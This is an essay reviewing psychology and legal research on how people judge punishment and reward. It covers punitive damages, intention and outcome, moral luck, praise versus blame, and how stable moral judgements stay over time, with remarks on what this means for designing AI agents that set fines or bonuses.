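Experience might give judges a unit even if jurors lack one. *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues, 2002) compared judges with juries across nearly 9,000 trials. It found no substantial difference in how often the two awarded punitive damages, or in how the awards rose with compensation. Jury awards were more spread out, but very few went beyond what a judge might have given. But judges and juries hear different kinds of case, so these records can't show how much judges would differ over the same one.

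In an experiment Feigenson describes, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave judges and ordinary people the same accident scenarios. An airline had declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door, and an accident followed. Of the ordinary respondents, 84% would have awarded punitive damages, compared with about 30% of some 90 judges. The judges' figure rose to 69% in the version where 290 people died. The judges were divided too, and these figures cover only whether to punish, not how much. Feigenson doubts that experts would do any better than laypeople at choosing an amount on a scale with no reference point.

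Prison sentences raise a similar difficulty, although a human lifetime limits their length. Legislators can narrow the gap between harsh and lenient judges by setting sentencing ranges, which give judges the unit they otherwise lack.

### Choosing a conversion rule

Sunstein and colleagues tested a way to set punitive damages in which juries would only rate how severely to punish, and a formula would convert the rating into dollars. They fitted a curve linking punishment ratings to the whole sample's median dollar award, separately for medium and large firms. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings came closer to that median than the verdicts of juries that set dollar amounts. In Joan's case, with a medium-sized firm and a severe injury, the typical error fell from $913,481 to $402,414. They tested the curve on the same cases they had used to fit it, so the gain would probably be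 smaller on new cases.

Such a formula makes awards more predictable, but someone still has to decide what it should reproduce. Sunstein and colleagues consider two options. In the first, which they call "predictable populism", the formula follows the amounts the population would choose. In the second, experts work out how a given payment would affect a defendant and set the formula accordingly. Sunstein and colleagues doubt that ordinary people know these effects. If people don't, the median of a large survey would be stable but not well informed.

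Designers of a formula must also decide whether a rich offender should pay more. Respondents rated large and medium-sized firms as deserving equally severe punishment, but made the large ones pay about twice as much, an average of $1,009,994 against $526,398. Charging large firms more makes sense if the aim is to make the offender suffer. On a standard economic view of deterrence, the payment should depend on the harm and the chance of escaping liability, not on the firm's wealth.

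A court can instead tie punishment to compensation. In the Exxon case, the Supreme Court reduced a punitive award of $2.5 billion to $500 million and suggested that the constitutional limit might be a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010), in *Variability in Punitive Damages*, argue that their data do not support applying that ratio widely. In the vignettes, the ratio would cap the punitive award at $200,000 in all 28 versions, a tenth of the median award in the harshest version of Joan's case. The same cap would apply to firms that respondents barely wanted to punish and to firms they rated above 5 out of 6, so it would discard much of the ranking on which people agreed.

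An AI agent that sets fines would also need a rule of this kind. Training it on people's rankings or 0–6 ratings could teach it which firm deserves the larger fine, but the data would contain no amounts. If it were trained on dollar awards from a few people, it would learn those people's own dollar scales. A large sample would give a steadier figure, as the 30-person juries suggest, but the agent's designers would still have to justify basing fines on the amounts people happen to name. The same difficulty presumably applies to an agent that sets bonuses, although these experiments tested only punishment.

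## What changes the judgement: the act, the intention, the outcome or the person?

Before a jury can decide on an amount of money or a prison term, it has to judge how badly someone behaved. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) gives the example of Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar and drive home drunk on snowy roads. Both lose control of their cars, and Hal hits a tree while Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, Hal can expect a $250 fine, while Peter faces between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. The two men seem to have behaved equally badly, yet it feels wrong to fine Peter only $250 or to send Hal to prison.

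### Intention and outcome

Cushman wrote eight short stories, each in eight versions. The versions differed in whether the actor believed the act would cause harm, whether the actor wanted it to, and whether harm followed. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding in a sculpture class. Each respondent read one version of every story and answered the same question about all of them, such as how wrong the behaviour was or how much punishment the actor deserved. Each question had 160 respondents.

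Jenny's story shows the pattern that Cushman found on average across all eight.

| | The metal burns her partner's hand | Her partner happens to let go |
|---|---|---|
| Jenny expects and wants to burn her partner | Highest ratings on every question | Nearly as wrong, but blame and punishment fall further |
| Jenny expects and wants only to join the metal | Wrongness rises little, but blame and punishment rise more | Lowest ratings on every question |

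In the other versions, Jenny either knows that the heat will burn her partner but doesn't want it to, or wants it to but has no idea that it will. This let Cushman work out how much of the variation between versions of a story came from each factor, with interactions and error accounting for the rest.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
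| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the actor deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

What Jenny believed and wanted mattered more than the outcome on every question, even punishment. Belief also mattered more than desire. In Cushman's example, a host who serves a guest a cake he believes is poisonous does something wrong even if he has no wish to hurt the guest, but a host who only hopes the cake is poisonous, without believing it, does not. The exact percentages depend on the stories. The harms included a burned hand and a broken ankle, and the outcome would probably have explained more of the variation if some versions had ended in a death.

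Intention and outcome had mostly additive effects on blame and punishment. Cushman tested an older theory that people blame someone only if they first find that the person caused harm. His respondents blamed Jenny for trying to burn her partner even when she failed, and blamed her slightly for an accident. He concluded that people use two separate processes. In one they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other they start from the act and consider what the actor had in mind.

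A further experiment supports this. Brown, a runner, sprinkles poppy seeds on his rival's salad because he is certain, wrongly, that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is fine. In the other he dies from an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. Brown does the same thing in both versions and causes no harm in either, but 34.5% of respondents gave him no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when he lived. In a second sample the figures were 45% and 16%. Cushman thinks that a death makes people look for its cause, and that once they find the hazelnuts, some of them stop thinking about Brown's intentions. Some respondents may also have thought they were being asked about responsibility for the death, which Brown didn't cause.

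### The act itself

People also judge acts differently when the results are the same. Cushman and Young (2011) note that people judge killing to be worse than letting someone die, and harm used as a means to a greater good to be worse than harm that is only a side effect. Their study found that both distinctions affect non-moral judgements too. Whether someone acted or failed to act affects moral judgement mainly through people's views on what caused the harm, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect does so mainly through their views on what the actor intended. Much of the apparent response to the act itself is therefore a response to causation and intention.

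Intention seems to matter as much when people judge disgusting acts, such as breaking taboos about food or sex, as when they judge harmful ones. Early studies suggested that people pay less attention to intention when an act disgusts them. However, *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on when intentions matter, cites newer experiments that gave respondents equally clear information about intentions in both kinds of case. The difference then disappeared, including in Iran, where purity has an important place in morality.

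### Is moral luck a considered view?

If people judge Peter more harshly than Hal only because a girl was in his way, he has bad moral luck, because they are judging him by a result he did not control. In Kneer and Machery's study, respondents judged Anna, whose son drowned in the bath, more harshly than Beth, whose son was fine, mainly when they read about only one of the mothers. Of those who read both stories, 89% rated the mothers' actions as equally wrong and 87% rated the mothers as equally blameworthy, but only 64% gave them equal punishment.

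A contrastive design makes the comparison even more explicit by asking respondents how far they agree with a statement such as "Anna deserves just as much punishment as Beth". Kneer and Machery used this design with 89 people. Skoczeń (2023), in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, used it with 103 people and a different case. A botanist poisons a neighbour's tree because it blocks her view, but has second thoughts a few days later and injects an antidote into the soil. In one version the antidote works, and in the other the tree dies.

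| Respondents who completely agreed that both actors were equal in | Child left near a bath | Poisoned tree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 70% |
| Blame | 60% | 71% |
| Punishment | 32% | 59% |

In total, 82% of people agreed at least somewhat that the two botanists should be punished equally, but only 52% agreed for the two mothers. It is not clear why, because the cases differ in many ways. For example, the loss of a tree is much less serious than the death of a child, and both botanists had tried to undo the damage. In a third case, about a toymaker who uses paint that might contain lead, 41% completely agreed that the punishment should be equal whether or not children died. The share of people who accept luck in punishment therefore varies from case to case.

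Skoczeń chose her case because the law in many countries is more lenient towards offenders who change their minds and succeed in preventing the harm. She describes an Indiana man who stabbed his uncle twice in the chest, then wept, dragged him into a car and sped to a hospital. Because the uncle survived, the man could ask for a lighter punishment. Under most American laws, he could not have asked for one if his uncle had died, however hard he had tried to save him.

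Luck mattered much more when Skoczeń showed each of 217 other people only one ending. Their average punishments for the two endings differed by 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 among the 73 people who rated both botanists. The gap in blame was 0.62 among people who saw one ending and 0.20 among those who rated both, where it was not statistically significant.

Kneer and Machery attribute the larger effect to hindsight. In another experiment, 566 people each read about one mother and estimated how likely an accident had been. Those who read that the child drowned put the chance at 59% on average, and those who read that he was fine put it at 47%. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have foreseen a high risk, though they did not think she actually knew more about it. In the toymaker case, once Kneer and Machery accounted for perceived risk and carelessness,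 the outcome had no detectable effect of its own on wrongness or blame, but it still affected punishment. Nobes and colleagues (2023) report a similar pattern for accidents, which people usually punish severely only if the actor was careless and the result was bad.

It may have been reasonable for the respondents who saw one version to revise their view of the risk, because a child drowning within five minutes is some evidence that leaving him was dangerous. Kneer and Machery reply that carelessness depends on the risk at the time of the decision, which was the same for both mothers. I see nothing wrong with learning from an outcome when the risk is unknown, but the same respondents would presumably not want Anna's punishment to depend on the outcome once they knew about Beth.

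Some people who see both versions may judge them alike just to look fair, but people give similar answers to a general question with no story attached. Kneer and Machery asked 121 people about two actors who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, one of whom causes a very bad outcome by chance. About three quarters agreed that the two are equal in wrongness and blame, and just over half agreed that they deserve equal punishment. Moral luck in judgements of wrongness and blame therefore seems to come mostly from seeing one case alone, but a large minority accept it for punishment even after comparing the cases.

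Juries and bystanders usually hear about the driver who killed a child, but not about one who took the same risk and got home safely. A model trained on ratings of single cases would therefore learn the effect of hindsight along with the other influences on those ratings.

### Character, act and result together

Most of these experiments tell respondents little about what kind of person the actor is. In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) varied the actor's character along with the deed and its consequences to test their Agent-Deed-Consequence model. According to the model, people quickly evaluate the actor's character and intentions, the deed, and its consequences, then combine these evaluations into an overall judgement. The judgement is positive if all three are good and negative if all three are bad. In mixed cases, two good components may make up for a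 bad one. For example, people may excuse a bad result if a well-meaning person did the right thing.

Dubljević and colleagues wanted everyday situations as well as dramatic ones, because most research on moral judgement uses striking and artificial cases. They began with seven vignettes and dropped any that experts found implausible, that volunteers found confusing, or in which changing a component did not reliably change how people saw that component. This left one low-stakes situation and one high-stakes situation.

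In the low-stakes experiment, each respondent judged several versions of a situation. A better character, a better deed and a better result each made the situation more morally acceptable, but the effect of one component depended on the others. This differs from Cushman's finding that belief, desire and outcome mostly add up. The difference matters to anyone who wants to score the components separately and then sum them.

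In the high-stakes experiment, each respondent saw only one version, and the three components affected the judgement to different degrees. Respondents' age, sex, education and social status made no difference, but their general moral preferences partly changed how much weight they gave to character and consequences. Because the two experiments differed in design as well as in stakes, comparing them cannot show the effect of the stakes alone. Both experiments also measured moral acceptability, which is different from how much punishment someone deserves.

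Character can also affect how people see the other components. In an experiment by Mark Alicke that Kupfer and colleagues describe, a driver speeds home and causes an accident. Respondents thought he had a worse state of mind, such as being more reckless, if he was hurrying to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present, even though the driving and the accident were the same. In the case of the two mothers, the outcome similarly changed what respondents believed about carelessness.

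### Friends and strangers

The actor's relationship to the person judging them matters too. Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, studied this among Chinese university students with a three-player game. The first player divides 100 yuan with a second, who cannot refuse. The student watches and can spend any part of their own 50 yuan to take twice that amount from the first player. In a pilot experiment with 136 students, half named a close friend and imagined that this friend was dividing the money unfairly. They punished the friend less than the other students punished a stranger.

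This leniency had limits, as students punished an unfair friend more if his victim was another of his friends than if the victim was a stranger. Xiang and colleagues explain this by deterrence. If someone cheats strangers, his friends may feel safe, but if he cheats a friend, they could be next. Their later experiments support this explanation. Students felt more threatened when the offender had the same relationship to the victim as to them, and this statistically accounted for some of the extra punishment.

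The game does not directly measure what people think an offender deserves, because a student who spends less on punishing a friend may still think the friend deserves the punishment. But in questionnaire studies that Kupfer and colleagues review, people also rate the same offence as less wrong and less deserving of punishment when a friend or relative commits it. Group loyalties have a similar effect. In one American study, people blamed an offender less after learning that the offence was an accident or that the offender had a good reason for it, but this reduction was smaller when the offender supported the opposing political party.

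### Asking for "more" or "less"

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the cases and the people in them stay the same. In *Reluctance to Downplay*, Geiser, Silver and Small (2025) asked 593 Americans to compare five pairs of crimes. In each pair, one crime was plainly worse, such as killing three people instead of one, or kidnapping four children instead of two. Half the respondents said which crime deserved more severe punishment, and the other half said which deserved less severe punishment. Both groups could also answer that the two crimes deserved the same punishment.

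| Answer | Asked which deserves more | Asked which deserves less |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the worse crime more | 63.8% | 38.6% |
| Punish both equally | 34.8% | 59.9% |
| Punish the lesser crime more | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The two questions are logically equivalent, because if one crime deserves more punishment, the other deserves less. Geiser and colleagues think people avoid saying that a serious crime deserves less punishment because this could sound like making light of the crime. They found the largest effect for school shootings and sexual assault, where failing to condemn the offender would look worst, and no clear effect for bar fights or dented cars.

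The order of cases has a similar effect on prison sentences. In another experiment, respondents sentenced two offenders one after the other, such as a man who had attacked one person with a knife and a man who had attacked two. Respondents who started with the lesser crime gave both offenders the same sentence 23% of the time, compared with 63% for those who started with the worse crime. So although people are less likely to punish bad luck when they see two cases together, irrelevant factors such as the order of the cases can still affect their judgements.

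In the side-by-side experiment with five pairs of crimes, respondents judged wrongness differently from punishment. Even when Geiser and colleagues asked which crime in a pair was more wrong, 77% of answers rated the two equally wrong. This fits Cushman's finding that the amount of harm affects judgements of punishment much more than judgements of wrongness, although the offenders who harmed more people in this experiment may also have intended more harm.

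### Which factors people stand by

People readily defend judging others by what they knew and intended. Criminal law in Britain and the United States usually judges this way too, punishing intentional wrongs more heavily than reckless ones, and reckless ones more heavily than careless ones. But most people reject luck as a reason to call one act more wrong than another, or one person more blameworthy. Changing an answer because the question used "less" instead of "more" also seems hard to defend, though Geiser and colleagues did not ask their respondents to defend it.

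People disagree about whether harm should increase punishment when the actor could not control it. Supporting the increase need not be a mistake, because punishment can have purposes besides giving people what they deserve. Kupfer and colleagues give the example of dog owners. Many places once excused an owner the first time a dog bit someone, since the owner might not have known it was dangerous. Many now hold the owner liable for the first bite, which gives owners a reason to be careful and means courts don't have to find out what they knew. Someone can support that rule without thinking that owners whose dogs bite are worse people than owners whose dogs don't.

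In studies that Kupfer and colleagues cite, respondents thought it morally right for people to be more lenient towards their friends and family. But they found it unacceptable for a professor choosing between students to favour a relative. They would probably also object to favouritism by a judge, or by a machine that judged on behalf of the public.

It is harder to decide whether character should affect a judgement. Someone might openly argue that a drug smuggler deserves a harsher sentence for the same accident, but would struggle to justify treating what was in his house as evidence that he drove more recklessly.

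### Does intention matter everywhere?

Most of the respondents so far were American. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, used the same method in ten societies to test whether people everywhere take an actor's reasons into account. Eight were small-scale societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders and small farmers, and two were Western communities, in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. The influence of intentions on moral judgement varied substantially between societies, and in some cases intentions made no difference. People in the two Western communities gave intentions more weight than people in the other eight societies.

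Kupfer and colleagues suggest that intentions are less useful to know where kinship largely decides whom people live and work with, because people there are less able to replace someone who hurt them on purpose. Where whole families answer for what a member does, it may also be easier to settle a dispute by agreeing that a man caused a death than by arguing over whether he meant to. These explanations are plausible but hard to test with ten societies, which differ in many other ways. There are also exceptions. Among Turkana cattle raiders in East Africa, people discuss a suspected deserter's motives, such as cowardice, before they punish him.

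Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that people everywhere judge some matters only by actions and outcomes, so the results don't divide cultures into those that care about intentions and those that don't. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes people in Madagascar who expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. The punishment can fall on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people understand how intention bears on other wrongs, and even on incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that these people are considering both whether the couple are to blame and the more troubling question of what incest would mean for society. Researchers whose questionnaire covered only how bad the act was could mistake an answer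 about society for an answer about blame.

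## Is deserving reward the mirror image of deserving punishment?

Almost all the evidence so far concerns bad behaviour. An agent that hands out bonuses or prizes also needs judgements about good behaviour. The easiest way to get them would be to reverse the findings about punishment, but this works only if people treat reward as the opposite of punishment. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing praise with blame, and less often by asking about money.

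### One decision with two side effects

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published two stories that differ in a single word. In one, the chairman of a company hears that a new project will increase profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The project goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other story, the project will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent to helping it.

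Most people said the first chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but most did not think the second helped it intentionally. According to *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, Knobe's respondents were also considerably more willing to blame the first chairman for the bad side effect than to praise the second for the good one.

The difference between praise and blame is easy to defend. People expect a chairman to care about harm he causes, so his indifference is a fault when the side effect is bad, but it earns him little credit when the side effect is good. The difference in the answers about intention is harder to defend, since both chairmen foresaw the side effect and neither was aiming for it. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, reports that people are also more likely to say that the first chairman knew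 about the outcome and was in favour of it than to say this of the second. Ngo and colleagues (2015) argue in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* that emotion leads people to call the harm intentional, whereas ideas about what is statistically normal lead them to deny that the help was intentional.

### Is blame stronger than praise?

*Asymmetric morality* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2019) tested two hypotheses on a wider range of behaviour. The "amplified blame" hypothesis predicts that people blame a bad act more than they praise an equally good one. The "differentiated blame" hypothesis predicts that people distinguish more finely between thinking about an act, wanting to do it and planning it when they assign blame than when they give praise.

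To find equally good and bad acts, the researchers first had people rate various acts on a scale from −5 (negative) to +5 (positive). Setting fire to one's house for the insurance money scored −4.53, and paying a month's rent for a family facing eviction scored +4.53. In one experiment, 92 adults waiting at a public transit centre rated blame and praise on separate scales from 0 to 7. In another, 55 adults used a single scale from −5 (a lot of blame) to +5 (a lot of praise). The table leaves out the minus signs.

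| | Thinking about it | Wanting to do it | Planning to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, separate scales | 3.13 | 3.60 | 4.40 |
| Praise, separate scales | 3.47 | 3.52 | 3.87 |
| Blame, single scale | 1.20 | 1.88 | 2.51 |
| Praise, single scale | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.58 |

Participants gave at least as much praise for thinking about a good deed as blame for thinking about a bad one, but blame rose much faster as the person being judged came closer to acting. On average, the two trends differed by 0.67 standard deviations. An earlier experiment with 182 students found a smaller difference of the same kind, even though each student judged only thoughts, only intentions or only completed acts.

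Guglielmo and Malle tested whether people simply see a plan to do something bad as a better sign of what will happen than a plan to do something good. Among 263 other respondents, the perceived likelihood of acting rose equally fast for good and bad deeds. They suggest instead that people use blame partly to stop others before they act, so it matters how close someone is to acting. Praising a mere plan could weaken the incentive to carry it out.

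There was weaker evidence that blame is stronger than praise overall. Across seven samples, blame exceeded praise by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The results look more consistent when grouped by how people answered.

| How respondents rated the good and bad acts | Blame minus praise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Same people, single scale | 0.70, 0.56 |
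| Different people, separate scales | 0.34, 0.34, 0.59 |
| Same people, separate scales | −0.06, −0.10 |

Excluding one good deed that respondents found much less positive than the others lowers the 0.70 to 0.50. It is unclear why people who rated both kinds of act on separate scales gave as much praise as blame, and with so few samples the pattern could be chance. Still, whether praise looks weaker than blame seems to depend on the questionnaire's format. Equal ratings on separate scales don't prove that people give equal amounts of praise and blame, because the most praise a respondent can imagine may not equal the most blame.

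### Intention and outcome in praise

Cushman's respondents relied more on what an actor believed and wanted than on the outcome when they assigned blame. *Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) tested whether praise works the same way, using online respondents mostly in their early twenties. In one harmful story, Sun Yao sprays insecticide. In some versions she believes her neighbour is at home, and in others she believes the neighbour is out. The neighbour is either poisoned or unharmed. In one helpful story, Zhou Yan warns a skier about rubbish on the slope. In some versions she believes he is a beginner in danger, and in others an expert who can easily avoid it. The warning either prevents a fall or turns out to be unnecessary.

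In the first pair of experiments, 623 people judged six harmful stories and 628 judged six helpful ones. They rated the actor's intention, the outcome, and how much blame or praise the actor deserved. In the second pair, some respondents imagined being the neighbour or the skier. The table shows how many standard deviations blame or praise rose for each one-standard-deviation rise in the rating of intention or outcome, with the other rating held constant.

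| Judgement | Intention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blame by onlookers, first experiments | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Blame by onlookers, second experiments | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Blame by people imagining they were harmed | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Praise by onlookers, first experiments | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Praise by onlookers, second experiments | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Praise by people imagining they were helped | 0.36 | 0.58 |

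Onlookers blamed others mainly for their intentions but praised them somewhat more for the outcome. Much of this difference disappeared when people imagined being affected by the act themselves, because they then based blame mainly on the outcome too.

It is not certain that onlookers' praise depends more on outcome than on intention. In a third experiment, the actor always prevented some harm, either minor or life-threatening, and onlookers' praise depended about equally on intention and outcome. The stories may also understate the role of intention. Zhou Yan warns the skier even when the skier seems to be in no danger, so the "neutral" intention is still friendly. Knobe's second chairman had no friendly intention and received little praise despite the good result.

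Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020), in *A Theory of Moral Praise*, conclude from earlier research that the size of the outcome matters less for praise than for blame. This may be compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, although the two seem to conflict. The first two pairs of experiments varied whether the actor did any good, whereas much of the research behind the theory varied how much good someone did. For example, people consider a player in an economic game more moral as a selfish split becomes more equal, but they don't consider a player who gives everything away more moral than one who splits equally. They also think no better of someone who exceeds a promise than of someone who keeps it.

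According to research that Anderson and colleagues review, people consider how much good was done when they compare several good deeds, but not when they judge one deed alone. People could therefore give nearly equal ratings to deeds they judge separately, even if they would readily rank those deeds when comparing them.

### Motive, duty and effort

Anderson and colleagues argue that praise and blame differ because they serve different purposes. Blaming the wrong person can lead to undeserved punishment, retaliation or a lost friendship, so people have reason to check who caused the harm and whether they meant to. Mistaken praise does little harm, and they argue that its main purpose is to build relationships with good partners, so it depends more on what a deed reveals about someone's character. People praise helpers less if they help grudgingly, boast about it or benefit personally, and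 more if they make a sacrifice.

Anderson and colleagues found 22 papers comparing praise and blame, and they count 20 as supporting their theory. However, they developed the theory with those findings in mind, so the findings support it less strongly than a successful prediction would. It is also unclear whether the theory applies to reward as well as praise. Unlike a mistaken compliment, a bonus for the wrong employee costs money and may leave less for someone who deserved it. Anderson and colleagues list the relation between praise and reward as an open question.

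Praise also depends on what people already owe each other. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, asked 150 Americans to name one action that is a duty and one that goes beyond duty. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated the praise deserved at 3.84 for doing the duty and 5.53 for going beyond duty. They assigned more blame for failing to do the duty (4.81) than for failing to do the other action (3.26). Because respondents chose their own examples, the two kinds of action also differed in other ways, such as who benefited. Duties towards other people were mostly towards close family and others close to the respondent, while the actions beyond duty that helped someone were mostly for strangers or other distant people.

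Whether an act goes beyond duty depends on the person's role. A doctor who saves a life is doing her job, but an engineer who saves one has probably done more than anyone required of her. A machine given only a description of what happened could not determine how much praise each deserves.

Effort comes closest to having mirror-image effects on reward and punishment. Bigman and Tamir (2016), in *The road to heaven is paved with effort*, found that people judged bad actors more harshly and good actors more favourably when the act took more effort, whatever the outcome. People seemed to treat effort as a sign of how important the goal was to the actor. Effort also affected how much money people assigned as a reward. In that kind of experiment, some people solve maths puzzles to earn donations for charity, and others then decide how much reward the solvers deserve.

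Effort may matter less for wages. In *See me, judge me, pay me*, Roth, Tissot and colleagues (2025) described two office workers, Anna and Sophie, who process the same number of orders equally well. Anna finds the work easy and Sophie finds it hard. Some of the 859 American respondents in this experiment read about two men instead. Respondents rated the worker who struggled as more moral, by 0.30 to 0.37 standard deviations, but suggested almost the same pay for both, $26.28 an hour for the one who struggled and $26.37 for the other. They also said they would be happier to work with the one who found the work easy.

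Respondents had seen that the average wage was $24, which may have made their answers more similar. But effort also made no difference to pay in a second experiment, about caring for elderly parents, where respondents saw no average wage. They may have thought of pay as the price of the work, which was the same for both people, rather than as a reward for virtue. Roth and colleagues note that earlier studies did find an effect of effort on suggested pay, so the question is still open.

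### Do people agree on who deserves a reward?

In *Sense of Personal Control Intensifies Moral Judgments of Others’ Actions*, Cornwell and Higgins (2019) used similar tasks to study reward and punishment. They asked 115 Americans to imagine being a judge. Some sentenced a 17-year-old who had sprayed offensive words on a school wall to between 5 and 35 hours of community service, knowing that 20 hours was typical. Others awarded a 17-year-old volunteer a scholarship of between $2,500 and $8,500, knowing that $5,000 was typical.

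Respondents who felt more in control of their own decision gave the volunteer more money. They also tended to give the vandal more hours, though that result was not statistically significant. Feeling in control might therefore make people both more generous and harsher. But Guglielmo and Malle cite research by Wiltermuth and colleagues (2010) in which people's tendency to condemn bad behaviour was unrelated to their tendency to praise good behaviour. If that is right, how harshly someone judges offenders doesn't help predict how generously they would reward a good deed.

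Cornwell and Higgins had each respondent judge only one young man, so their results cannot show whether people agree on who deserves more. Guglielmo and Malle, Li and colleagues, and Roth and colleagues mostly compare average ratings, which do not show how far individuals agree. There is therefore much less evidence on whether people agree about reward than on whether they agree about punishment.

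Researchers could easily adapt Robinson and Kurzban's card-ranking task to good deeds. As with crimes, the most informative cards would describe similar cases, such as two gifts to charity that differ in size and in how much the giver could afford.

### One scale or two?

The best argument for a single scale comes from research, cited by Guglielmo and Malle, in which people perceived good and bad moral character as opposite ends of one dimension. Nearly everyone would also place a murderer below someone who rescues a child, and a single scale is reasonable for a rough ordering like this.

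Giving the two halves of the scale a common unit is much harder to justify. If a burglary scores −3 and a rescue +3, a burglar who later rescues a child scores zero and deserves neither punishment nor reward. Many people might prefer to punish the burglary and reward the rescue separately. Testing this would require cases in which one person does both.

The zero point between deserving reward and deserving punishment is also hard to locate. In the study of duties, praise for doing something was only weakly correlated with blame for not doing it (0.24 for duties and 0.13 for actions beyond duty). What someone deserves for acting is therefore a poor guide to what they deserve for failing to act.

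Separate scales for punishment and reward fit this evidence better, and they allow one person to deserve both. An agent's designers would then need to collect judgements about good deeds separately. If they reversed people's judgements of blame instead, the agent would give Knobe's second chairman a large reward for helping an environment he didn't care about.

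## Do people give the same judgement on a second occasion?

Researchers who want an AI system to reflect people's moral views usually survey each person once. This is enough only if people would give the same answers later. Few studies have tested this, and most of those used cases about sacrificing lives or allocating scarce treatment, so there is little evidence on judgements about reward and punishment.

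### One week apart

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports a study in which 288 people, nearly all British, judged the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone can save several people by causing one death. For example, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. The characters had different names the second time, to make the cases harder to recognise.

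The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. Almost half the ratings (49%) changed, by about two points on average. For 14% of the ratings, the respondent switched between saying that the person should act and saying that they should not. These reversals averaged 3.6 points. The reversal rate ranged from 8% in the surgeon's case to 20% in a case about diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one. The reversals were spread across many respondents, with 54% reversing at least one of their six answers and only about 5% reversing more than two.

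These dilemmas are designed to be hard, so people might waver more on them than on other moral questions. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared them with general statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. In data from 127 people who rated such statements three times, 13% to 20% of ratings switched sides over two and a half years, depending on the topic, and 10% to 15% over the following year. The rate for the dilemmas, 14%, is not unusually high by comparison.

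The similarity also suggests that most of the change does not build up over time. If people were steadily revising their views, far more answers should differ after years than after a week. The comparison is rough, though, because the questions and respondents were different.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a task closer to how researchers train AI systems. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life gained from a transplant, child dependents, past drinking and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, with up to three days between sessions. The results come from 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions.

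Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people would not recognise them. For each person and each repeated choice, Keswani and colleagues calculated

response stability = (times the person gave their more frequent answer) / (times the person saw the choice).

Someone who picks the same patient in 8 out of 10 showings has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but someone choosing by coin toss would usually score higher, because one side tends to come up more often by chance. Over six showings, the number in three sessions, coin tossing gives 0.66 on average.

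Participants gave their less frequent answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Their answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less stable when the features were evenly split. Answers were also less stable when a participant's other answers implied that the choice was close, and when participants took many features into account. Slower responders were slightly less consistent, so careless clicking is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes.

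These percentages understate how often two answers would differ. If someone gives one answer 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, two of their answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The 14% reversal rate in the dilemma study came from comparing two answers, so it is not directly comparable with the 6% to 20% here.

Repeated choices show whether a person's answers change, but not whether their way of deciding has changed. To test the latter, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in a session, estimating how much each feature affected that person's choices. They then used the person's models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 random choices. Model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa. For example, if the models agree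 on 85% of choices and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7.

The models could differ even if the person had not changed, because each learned from a different set of choices. Differences from this cause should be about the same size however far apart the sessions are, but model stability fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). So at least some people probably did change how they decided.

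Response stability and model stability had a correlation of 0.65. People whose answers were stable came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. Those who scored low on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature.

Keswani and colleagues then trained several AI models to predict the choices, and all of them made more errors for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 16 percentage points for a neural network trained on one person's choices, and 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on all participants' choices. But GPT-2 made more errors than the models trained on one person's choices in every group, so its smaller gap does not mean it handled instability better. In three of four tests, a network trained on one session from each unstable person also became less accurate when predicting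 choices from progressively later sessions.

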